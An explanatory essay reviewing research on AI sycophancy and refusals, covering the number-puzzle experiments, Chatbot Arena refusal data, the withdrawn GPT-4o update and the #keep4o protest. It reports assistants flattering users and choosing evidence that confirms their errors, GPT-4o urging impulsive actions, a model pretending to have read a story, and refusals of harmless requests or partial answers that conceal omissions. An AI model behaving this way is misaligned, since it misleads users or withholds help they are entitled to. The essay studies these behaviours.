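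This doesn't fit well with the idea that people penalise false agreement once they can see the error. The students could run a function that printed their model's scores, and they rated their improvement lower when they had used the sycophantic chatbot. They seem to have known, at least roughly, that the work had gone badly, but they didn't hold it against the chatbot.

Many blamed themselves instead. One student thought the session had gone worse because of irrelevant or uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it an open question. Self-blame is harder on a quiz, because if the assistant confirms August and the answer key says May, the assistant was wrong. When a program still performs badly after a dozen changes, the cause could be the chatbot's advice, the student's use of it, or some error that neither has found. A user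 who sees a failure therefore still has to trace it to the assistant's agreement.

A beginner can also penalise the assistant for being right. One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the model could not be overfitting, meaning memorising its training data instead of learning a general pattern, because it had only six features. The chatbot corrected the student, who ignored the correction. The student still believed afterwards that overfitting might not be the problem, and so gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. People judge an assistant's answer with the same knowledge they used to reach their own, so those who most need correcting are often the least able to tell that the correction is right.

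### True examples that support a false belief

An assistant can mislead a user without saying anything false, which leaves the user no error to catch. The clearest demonstration uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only six of his 29 participants were right the first time they announced an answer, though 21 eventually found the rule. People mostly proposed sets that fitted their own theory. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted, and take this as support for a rule that was too narrow.

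Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, let an assistant choose the examples instead. Their 557 participants chatted with GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even, in any order. In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers, wrote down their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

Suppose a participant sees 2-4-6 and writes "the numbers go up by 2". Her next example depends on which assistant she has:

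- The *confirming* assistant might show her 8-10-12. This fits both her rule and the true one, so it can't tell her which is correct, but it feels like support.
- The *disconfirming* assistant might show her 2-8-14. This fits the true rule but not hers, so she has to think again. She could still believe that the numbers must rise in equal steps.
- The *random* assistant takes the next set from a prepared list of even numbers, whatever she has said. If that set were 40-6-22, she would have to give up every theory in which the numbers rise.

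Batista and Griffiths also tested a default assistant, with no instructions about which examples to choose, and an *agreeable* one told to praise the participant's thinking.

| Assistant | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | Not given |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

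People who got random examples found the rule five times as often as people with the default assistant. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming assistants was not statistically significant, so most of the evidence comes from the random group. That group likely did well because a random example tends to refute several theories at once, whereas a disconfirming example only has to refute the one the participant has just stated.

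The confidence figures are more worrying than the discovery rates. Most people in the random group failed too, but their confidence had dropped by 57 points, so they generally knew they had not solved the puzzle. About 94 per cent of people with the default assistant were wrong, and on average their confidence had risen slightly.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Having seen the first example *d₀*, she gives each possible rule *h* a probability *p(h | d₀)*. When a new example *d₁* arrives, she updates by Bayes' rule:

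p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

If the examples are a fair sample from the true rule, repeating this step leads her towards the truth. But a sycophantic assistant picks examples to fit *h\**, the rule she has just proposed, and she updates as if the sample were fair.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. The even numbers from 2 to 20 make 1,000 ordered sets of three if repeats are allowed, but only eight of these are runs of consecutive even numbers, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. Suppose the participant thinks the rules "consecutive even numbers" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and tells the assistant the first. If the assistant picked at random from the sets that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would turn up one time in eight under the first rule and one time in 1,000 under the second. Seeing it should therefore raise her confidence in the first rule from 50 per cent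 to over 99. But if the assistant chose 8-10-12 because it fitted what she said, she would have seen a set like that under either rule, so her confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

This can happen even if the user has no wish to be right. She only has to believe, mistakenly, that the assistant's examples are independent of what she told it. Batista and Griffiths also prove that if people propose rules in proportion to how probable they find them, such examples do not change the group's average belief in each rule, so individuals grow more certain but the group gets no closer to the truth.

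It is less clear whether the default assistant chose its examples out of sycophancy. A model asked for three even numbers may tend to produce neat, ascending ones regardless of the user's theory. The agreeable assistant, which was instructed to flatter people, did no worse than the default at helping them find the rule. The harm seems to come more from the selection of evidence than from the praise. In the political conversations, too, one-sided facts made people more extreme, but validation alone did not.

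Batista and Griffiths did not ask participants what they thought of the assistant. The closest measure of preference is how many gave up. In the random group, 16.1 per cent of participants never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. Some may have lost patience with examples that kept contradicting them, but they could also have left because the task had become harder. It would be useful to know how participants would have rated the confirming assistant after learning the rule. They might well have forgiven it, because every example it gave them was correct.

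The same gap between confidence and competence may appear on questions that have no answer key. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a trade-off between confidence and competence when people reason about moral questions with AI. They conclude that an assistant for personal deliberation should add some friction.

### Sycophantic advice that still helped

In the number puzzle, the assistant only gives examples. Ordinary advice also includes explanations, calculations and considerations the user had missed, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that these can do more good than the agreement does harm. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as working out a tax bill, splitting money between savings and shares, or deciding how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then made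 a final choice, either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes.

Among people who decided alone, those who leaned in opposite directions made final choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. Talking to the default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though the chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure: 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. The other 38 per cent apparently led some people to reconsider.

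A second version was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, and 77 per cent of the considerations it offered supported that leaning. It left the gap about where it would have been without any AI, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit but did not push people further in the direction they already favoured. Of the 249 researchers who forecast the results, 82 per cent had expected even the default chatbot to drive people further apart.

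A first inclination may be sound, so moving away from it isn't always an improvement. But in tasks with a correct answer, the default chatbot also reduced people's errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, though the difference wasn't always significant, and it raised people's certainty by more. The number puzzle showed a similar but much stronger pattern.

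The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks differ. Someone estimating a tax bill has the tax tables, and the chatbot can correct her method even while complimenting her on it, whereas someone solving the puzzle depends on the assistant for every piece of evidence after the first. Batista and Griffiths also had no group that worked without an assistant, so their results can't show that the default assistant left people worse off than no help. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had such a group, so it is better evidence on whether using a sycophantic assistant is worse than using none. But its result won't hold for every kind of advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when money was at stake, even though people preferred the AI.

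Participants in the 30 decisions rated each conversation soon after choosing, apparently without first learning how well they had done. They still rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference could be chance. People can therefore mark down excessive agreement without seeing an error, but only by a tiny amount. Changing the underlying model had a larger effect on usefulness ratings. Participants rated GPT-5.2 higher than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, nearly three times the effect of the extra sycophancy.

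Participants also asked for the chatbot more often in complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often in moral ones. In the first two kinds of task, they presumably wanted to get something right, and agreement was less useful to them.

The experiments suggest that seeing an error turns people against false agreement mainly when they can tell that the agreement was behind it. Carro's participants trusted an assistant less when its agreement was blatant, and the answer key made the decline in trust clearer. The students with the broken programs saw their failure but not its cause, and rated the two chatbots about the same. People solving the number puzzle saw no error and grew more confident.

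Beginners' ratings are therefore a poor way for developers to detect harmful agreement, even in technical work where success is easy to measure. A student who has just spent 15 minutes following bad advice may give it the same score as good advice. Even after running the program, she would need to see which of her ideas were wrong, and that the assistant had told her they were right, to rate the advice accurately.

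## Refusals and the user's wish to decide

Users may not notice when an assistant falsely agrees with them, but they notice an open refusal at once. Suppose a man's blood pressure has come down to normal since he started taking tablets. He concludes that he is cured and asks an assistant for a schedule for coming off them. The assistant could contradict him by explaining that the tablets are probably keeping his blood pressure down, and still describe how doctors usually reduce the dose. Or it could reply, "I can't help with that", which withholds the schedule and leaves his mistake uncorrected.

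A user who asks for a schedule and gets a refusal may give it one star because he resents the assistant for overruling him, or just because he still has no schedule. To tell these reasons apart, researchers need to compare refusals with replies that leave the task undone for some other reason.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena votes

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, made this comparison using 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two replies or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that was about 88 per cent accurate on replies it had not seen. In an *ethical refusal*, the assistant declines because the request seems harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because it lacks the information or the ability, as when a user asks for today's gold price. In a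 *disclaimer*, it adds an ethical or technical caveat but still attempts the task.

| Kind of reply | Number | Won (%) | Lost (%) | Tied (%) | Won against a normal answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36 | 33 | 31 | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 |
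| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 |

Technical refusals give a rough idea of how much users mind an undone task when the reply doesn't judge them. Pasch estimates that a technical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37, after adjusting for the competing models and for features of the replies such as length. On these figures, leaving the task undone accounts for more than half of the drop from an ethical refusal.

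The remaining 16 points may not all reflect resentment of moral judgement, because the two kinds of refusal followed different requests. Users can easily see why a model without internet access doesn't know today's gold price. But 70 per cent of the ethical refusals replied to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users may have marked these refusals down because they were unreasonable, and might have accepted an ethical refusal with a good reason.

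Pasch found some support for this. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7 per cent when it hadn't, and they won 15 per cent on requests about illegal activity. However, these figures don't account for the other model's reply. When a request is plainly harmful, that model is more likely to refuse too, so voters are less likely to be comparing a refusal with an answer. Just over half of the votes on requests about illegal activity were ties, as we would expect if both models often refused. The votes are therefore weak evidence that people accept refusals of harmful requests.

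### What users do after a refusal

A user who votes against a refusal doesn't necessarily leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large public collections of chat logs to study what users did after a refusal or an answer. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer another that is nearly identical. Kireyev compared users who happened to get a refusal with similar users who happened to get an answer, which comes close to an experiment.

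Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message, and had precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to about 10 points for the January 2024 version. Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. For one model, the raw gap was 21 points, but it fell to 3 after adjustment.

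Sending another message after a refusal doesn't show that the user approved of it. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 per cent of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed harder for it. A user who got a good answer may have left because he had what he needed. Kireyev also warns that both collections come from sites popular with enthusiasts and people testing the models, and the method can't show whether anyone stopped using a product altogether.

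Some users probably take refused requests elsewhere. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled people's choices on the same voting site, by then called LMArena. They conclude that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky requests.

### A false answer or no answer

Refusals can score very badly even when they have nothing to do with morality. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each answer was correct, false or a refusal. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four. Some refusals gave a reason, such as not finding enough relevant information.

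Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2 for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. We can estimate from the published differences that false answers averaged about 3.0 and correct ones about 3.8. "I'm unable to answer that question" contains no accusation, so most of the dissatisfaction must come from the missing answer.

Nahar and colleagues emphasise that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. The accuracy ratings imply averages of about 3.9 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.1 for false ones, so people still thought the false answers were moderately accurate. The finding therefore doesn't show that people knowingly preferred a falsehood, since someone who half believes a plausible answer has reason to be more satisfied than someone who gets no answer.

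Explanations raised average satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when the assistant refused twice. When it refused four times, the average was 1.4, and the improvement could have been due to chance. People didn't think an assistant that admitted ignorance was more accurate in its other answers than one that always answered. But refusing did little harm to the assistant's reputation, since overall ratings for qualities such as competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups.

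People who strongly dislike uncertainty were an exception. They rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the assistants that sometimes refused, and they were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. The users who most want an answer every time may therefore be the most likely to be misled by a wrong one.

### Explained refusals and vague help

Researchers have looked for ways to refuse that people mind less. An early study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared styles of denial with about 105 participants. According to Nahar and colleagues, participants found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than denials that offered more information.

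Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, extended this work to 480 Americans, who made 3,840 ratings. Participants read a question along with a motive for asking it. For example, someone asking how companies prevent network intrusions might be a security specialist or might want to break in. The reply took one of five forms:

- *Full help* answered the question.
- A *bare refusal* only declined.
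- An *explained refusal* gave a reason for declining.
- *Redirection* declined but offered related information.
- *Partial compliance* gave general information and left out the useful details, without saying that it was leaving anything out.

The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, worked out from the published regressions.

| Reply | Satisfied, harmless motive | Satisfied, harmful motive | Ethically appropriate, harmless motive | Ethically appropriate, harmful motive |
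|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Bare refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The style of reply mattered far more than the motive. Satisfaction was about 3.5 points higher with full help than with a bare refusal, while the motive never changed it by more than about 0.7 points. Zheng and colleagues call the effect of motive negligible, which is nearly right for satisfaction but less so for ethics, since people who imagined a harmful motive rated a bare refusal about a point more appropriate than others did.

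The paper also reports that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals, but on average they reacted less badly than other participants to bare and explained refusals. The regression behind the paper's claim includes a variable for whether the reply suited the motive. In this design, the reply and the motive already determine that variable, so the coefficients can't be interpreted separately. Only their sums can be interpreted, and those give the averages in the table.

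People who thought it appropriate to help someone with bad intentions may reasonably have judged the assistant on what it could know. It saw only the question, and the questions were ordinary, such as how vaccines work or how to light a fire without matches. The experiment provides little evidence about openly dangerous requests, and participants who only pretend to want to break into a network lose nothing if the assistant refuses.

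Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it lowers satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal does. They also say it acknowledges user autonomy, but this claim is hard to accept. The man with the tablets might read that changes to medication are usually gradual and depend on many factors. This is true, but if he thinks it is all the assistant has to offer, he won't know there is more to ask about, whereas after a bare refusal he would at least know to look elsewhere.

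The ratings can't settle this, because participants could object only to concealment they noticed. They rated partial compliance (4.4) about as transparent as an explained refusal (4.3), although the assistant told them it was holding something back only when it explained its refusal.

An assistant can also help in part and say so. It might tell the man that it won't write a schedule without knowing which drug he takes, that some blood pressure drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and what to ask his doctor. The most similar response in the experiment, redirection, scored well below partial compliance. This could be because it openly admitted to not fully helping, or because its information was less relevant to the question. Researchers could test these explanations by giving people the same partial answer and telling only some of them what it leaves out.

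### Which requests people want refused

Survey evidence on this point is limited. Zheng and colleagues asked participants which of four kinds of request chatbots should refuse: those involving offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information or violations of privacy. Tolerance varied by category. In the PRISM instructions, more people asked for guardrails than rejected them, but most didn't mention them.

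Survey questions about broad categories don't show which specific requests people think an assistant should refuse. Someone may agree that chatbots should refuse dangerous requests but not consider his own question about blood pressure tablets dangerous. Surveys would be more useful if they described specific requests and asked people to choose between full help, help with a warning, partial help that the assistant says is partial, and refusal.

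### Warnings and moral advice

Reactance is one possible explanation for why people dislike ethical refusals so much. If the assistant implies that a request is improper, the user may feel controlled and resist. The wording of refusals gives some grounds for that feeling. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed how chatbots regulate users' moral values when they refuse, and found that refusals tend to raise the stakes even though they open with an apology. The study analysed the chatbots' language, so it doesn't show how users felt.

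Giving moral reasons doesn't make refusals less popular, which suggests that a moral tone isn't the main problem. In the guardrail experiment, explained refusals scored higher for satisfaction than bare ones, even though the reason was typically that the information could enable harm. Among Pasch's ethical refusals, longer ones won more often. Kireyev found a similar pattern for one version of GPT-4, where short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The longer refusals in Pasch's and Kireyev's data may also have included suggestions or other useful content.

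Warnings that come with help are a better test than refusals of whether users resent moral caveats, because the user still gets the task done. One of Pasch's examples is a reply that discourages gambling and then supplies the betting formula the user wanted. After adjustment, an ethical disclaimer lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a technical disclaimer. If users especially resented moral caveats, the ethical disclaimer should have lowered it more. Users penalized ethical objections more than technical ones only when the model also withheld help.

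This makes reactance to moral language an unlikely explanation for most of the refusal penalty, but it doesn't rule out irritation with lectures. Pasch did not measure reactance, and votes on single replies can't show how a user reacts to getting the same warning for the tenth time. The experiment on self-driving cars found little reactance, but its chatbots didn't tell people how to behave. A proper test of lecturing would give every user the same help and vary whether the assistant adds nothing, states a risk or tells the user what he ought to do.

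The man with the tablets might welcome "your blood pressure may rise again within weeks" but dislike "you should take your health more seriously". A study that counts both as warnings would not show this difference.

### Assistants that object or act without being asked

An assistant can interfere with a user's decision by acting too independently, as well as by doing too little. Suppose the man mentions, while asking for a low-salt recipe, that he stopped taking his tablets on Monday. The assistant could give him the recipe and say nothing, ask whether he wants information about stopping, or warn him without asking. It could also message his doctor, which is the only one of these options that would take a decision away from him.

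The studies of refusal don't compare these options, and other research offers only indirect evidence. People gave low ratings to the accuracy-first assistant, which objected without being asked, but they may have done so because its replies were plainer and shorter. Hardly anyone mentioned assistant independence in the PRISM instructions, but in 2023 few people would have had an assistant that could send a message on their behalf.

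It is therefore too early to say that users want assistants to ask first. They might prefer an assistant that fixes typos without asking, but object strongly to one that cancels an appointment without asking. Asking takes the user's time, but acting without asking risks a mistake that the user has to undo. An experiment would need to include both good and bad interventions, because people shown only good ones will probably like an assistant that never asks.

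### Whether respecting autonomy means complying

The argument for compliance starts from the man's right to run his own life. He knows how much the side effects bother him and how much risk he will accept, while the assistant has little information about either and its estimate of the danger may be wrong. A company that trains its assistant to refuse makes the same decision for everybody who asks, including people whose doctors have already agreed they can stop.

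The opposing argument is that he can't decide well on false information. He wants to stop taking tablets he no longer needs. If he still needs them, an assistant that gives him a schedule without comment is helping him do something he never wanted to do. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considers someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose.

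These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they apply differently to correcting a fact, judging a choice and declining to help.

Correcting a fact usually supports autonomy on either view. If the assistant tells the man that his reading is normal because of the tablets, he can still stop taking them, and he now knows what he is choosing. The defender of compliance can fairly object to a correction that is wrong, trivial or endlessly repeated, but not to one that is just unwelcome.

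Judging the choice is more open to dispute. "That would be irresponsible" depends on how much weight he should give to side effects, inconvenience and a longer life, which is largely for him to decide. But if he asks whether stopping is a good idea, he has requested a frank opinion, and withholding one doesn't show him more respect. He can also ignore an opinion he didn't request. The complaint about autonomy is strongest if the assistant keeps pressing after he has understood the risk and made up his mind.

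Declining to help needs a further justification. The argument about false information supports telling him the truth, but it doesn't justify withholding the schedule once he knows the truth. There may be other reasons to withhold it, for example if he seems confused or if the assistant can't work out a safe dose without knowing the drug. Harm to other people is another reason to decline. The would-be intruder in the guardrail experiment can't appeal to his own autonomy, because the network he wants to enter belongs to somebody else.

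A bare refusal can also fail by both standards, because the man gets neither what he asked for nor an explanation of why his blood pressure is normal. He may then stop all his tablets at once, still believing he is cured.

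## What users did with deployed assistants: GPT-4o and Claude

In most of the experiments so far, people spent a few minutes with an assistant that a researcher had set up. People who use ChatGPT or Claude in their own lives argue with replies, protest when a product changes, and sometimes come back to say that the advice went wrong. They have something at stake, though their behaviour is harder to interpret than experimental results because several things usually change at once.

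### The update that OpenAI withdrew

GPT-4o became the standard model in ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI kept updating it. The April 2025 update lasted only a few days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates and what went wrong with this one.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets.

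The April update included fresher data, changes to memory, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that thumbs ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

Each change had looked beneficial individually. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings put the flattering one 0.5 points ahead. If thumbs ratings make up 30 per cent of the total score, the honest reply scores 0.06 points higher overall. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores 0.02 points higher. Two small changes to the weights can therefore combine to put the flattering reply ahead, even if neither would have done so alone.

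The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies and usage. These users seemed to like it. Staff who test new models by talking to them were less comfortable. Some thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy either. The company gave the users' favourable results more weight than the testers' unease.

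OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had complained about more than compliments. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

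### Why a change can win its test and still provoke complaints

An average rating can rise while a minority of users has a much worse time. Suppose an update leads 99 users in 100 to rate their chats 0.1 points higher, and the hundredth to rate them 3 points lower. The average rises by about 0.07 points. In a test with 10,000 people, 100 would be unhappy, but they would not be visible in the average. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The same share of those users would be 5 million people with good reason to complain.

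Ratings of single replies also don't measure the effect of repetition. A user may enjoy a compliment on a poem, then start to doubt it after getting the same compliment on a shopping list. In that post, OpenAI blames the update on focusing too much on "short-term feedback" and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The test also had a more basic weakness, which was that OpenAI had used thumbs ratings partly to train the new version and partly to judge it. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing, so the test can't reveal the mistake. The staff who talked to the model were useful because they weren't relying on those ratings.

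Unlike the people in the test, some critics were also reacting to replies written to someone else. A user may approve of praise for her own business plan because she thinks she deserves it, but someone who reads about ChatGPT celebrating a stranger's hunger has no such reason to approve.

The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that most users disliked the flattery. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the size of the A/B test, the margin by which the update did better, or the number of complaints. The A/B test doesn't show that users wanted more flattery either, because they may have liked the update for its fresher data or its changes to memory. In the experiments on everyday decisions and policy discussions, instructing a default assistant to flatter people more did not raise its ratings.

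### The protest at losing GPT-4o

A little over three months later, OpenAI faced almost the opposite complaint. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5, made it the default model and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). GPT-4o came back as an option for paying subscribers.

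OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that its newer models now had better personalities and more tone settings, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

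That percentage understates the demand. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paid subscribers could use the model menu, whereas OpenAI's figure appears to be a share of all users. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had a choice. That 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people. Even so, most subscribers evidently used another model, although many of them may have just kept the default.

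The people who protested in public were a much smaller group. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the nine days around the launch, written by only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts per account. Posting peaked around the final retirement.

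Neither collection can show how common these views were among users. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o, and people who cancelled their subscriptions may have stopped caring which models ChatGPT offered. The posts are better evidence of why the protesters objected so strongly.

### Warmth, habit or agreement

Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by the reasons users gave. About 23,000 posts contained at least one reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to how OpenAI had treated it.

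| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights, including choice and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Most of these posts counted towards two reasons. Wu's categories did not include agreement as a reason for liking GPT-4o. Someone who valued agreement would probably have written that the model understood her, which could count as emotional support or style.

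Attachment to the model was part of the protest. Lai and a second researcher found it in about 27 per cent of the August posts, and found dependence on the model for work in 13 per cent. One person called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business. Another complained that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions and added, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

Complaints were more mixed on Reddit, where people were not posting under a campaign's hashtag. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined posts on a large ChatGPT forum in the week after the launch. Of these, 12.2 per cent expressed frustration with or hatred of a version of the product, 11.3 per cent objected to the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control, and 7.6 per cent were about missing conversations. A total of 1,332 posts had at least one of these complaints. About 30 per cent of those posts also involved emotional use of ChatGPT,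 such as therapy or companionship, so most of the complaints were not obviously about losing a companion.

Many people thought GPT-5 was simply worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected reactions in Japanese and English, includes a user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a writer who had used GPT-4o to criticise fiction and thought it was good at spotting symbolism and irony. The writer complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't. This writer missed GPT-4o partly because it was a good critic, so the complaint doesn't seem to be a wish for flattery.

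The way OpenAI made the change also angered people. Lai searched the posts for particular phrases and found 72 that explicitly described a loss of choice. Thirty-one per cent of these also used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of the others, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai thinks something like reactance was at work, and that losing the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Someone who writes about losing a choice has already begun to write about rights, and the 72 posts were only 5 per cent of the total. (Lai warns that the search missed many relevant posts.)

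After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users still didn't fully control which model they got. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. Users who paid for GPT-4o because of how it handled such conversations lost the choice when they most wanted it.

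It is much harder to say whether the protesters missed being agreed with. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) says that GPT-4o was known for a complacent, people-pleasing style. People also tend to experience agreement as warmth, so some who praised the model's warmth may have been responding to its agreement. But when the Stanford team gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations about quarrels, both took the user's side about as often as an assistant instructed to validate people. Users who wanted agreement should therefore have found plenty of it in GPT-5. This suggests that the protest was mostly about something else, though the comparison covered only quarrels and the models may have behaved differently inside ChatGPT.

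Familiarity could explain much of why users were upset. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, so people had learned how to get what they wanted from it, and they lost it overnight. A user who had spent a year with a blunt assistant might have been just as upset to lose it. To separate the effects of familiarity and warmth, OpenAI would have had to replace GPT-4o with an equally warm but unfamiliar model for some users and a colder one for others. Its later models had warmth settings, and people still protested GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, but users satisfied with those settings had probably already switched to the newer models.

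The complaints of April and August are therefore compatible. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of GPT-4o in April, so the users who protested in August were missing a different version. The August protest shows that some users care a great deal about an assistant's manner and about choosing it for themselves, but it is weak evidence that they want an assistant to agree with them when they are wrong.

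### How often people argue with Claude

OpenAI's two cases show how people react when a company changes an assistant, while Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines ordinary conversations. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations on its website from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. It used a language model to find the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example whether to take a job. About three-quarters of these were about health, careers, relationships or money.

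Another automatic grader, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified whether Claude had been sycophantic. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. A typical failure was agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were 12 per cent of the total, so they made up about a third of the sycophantic ones.

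Users pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. Some criticised its first assessment, and others added many details from their own side. One person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its assessment when the person objected. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without.

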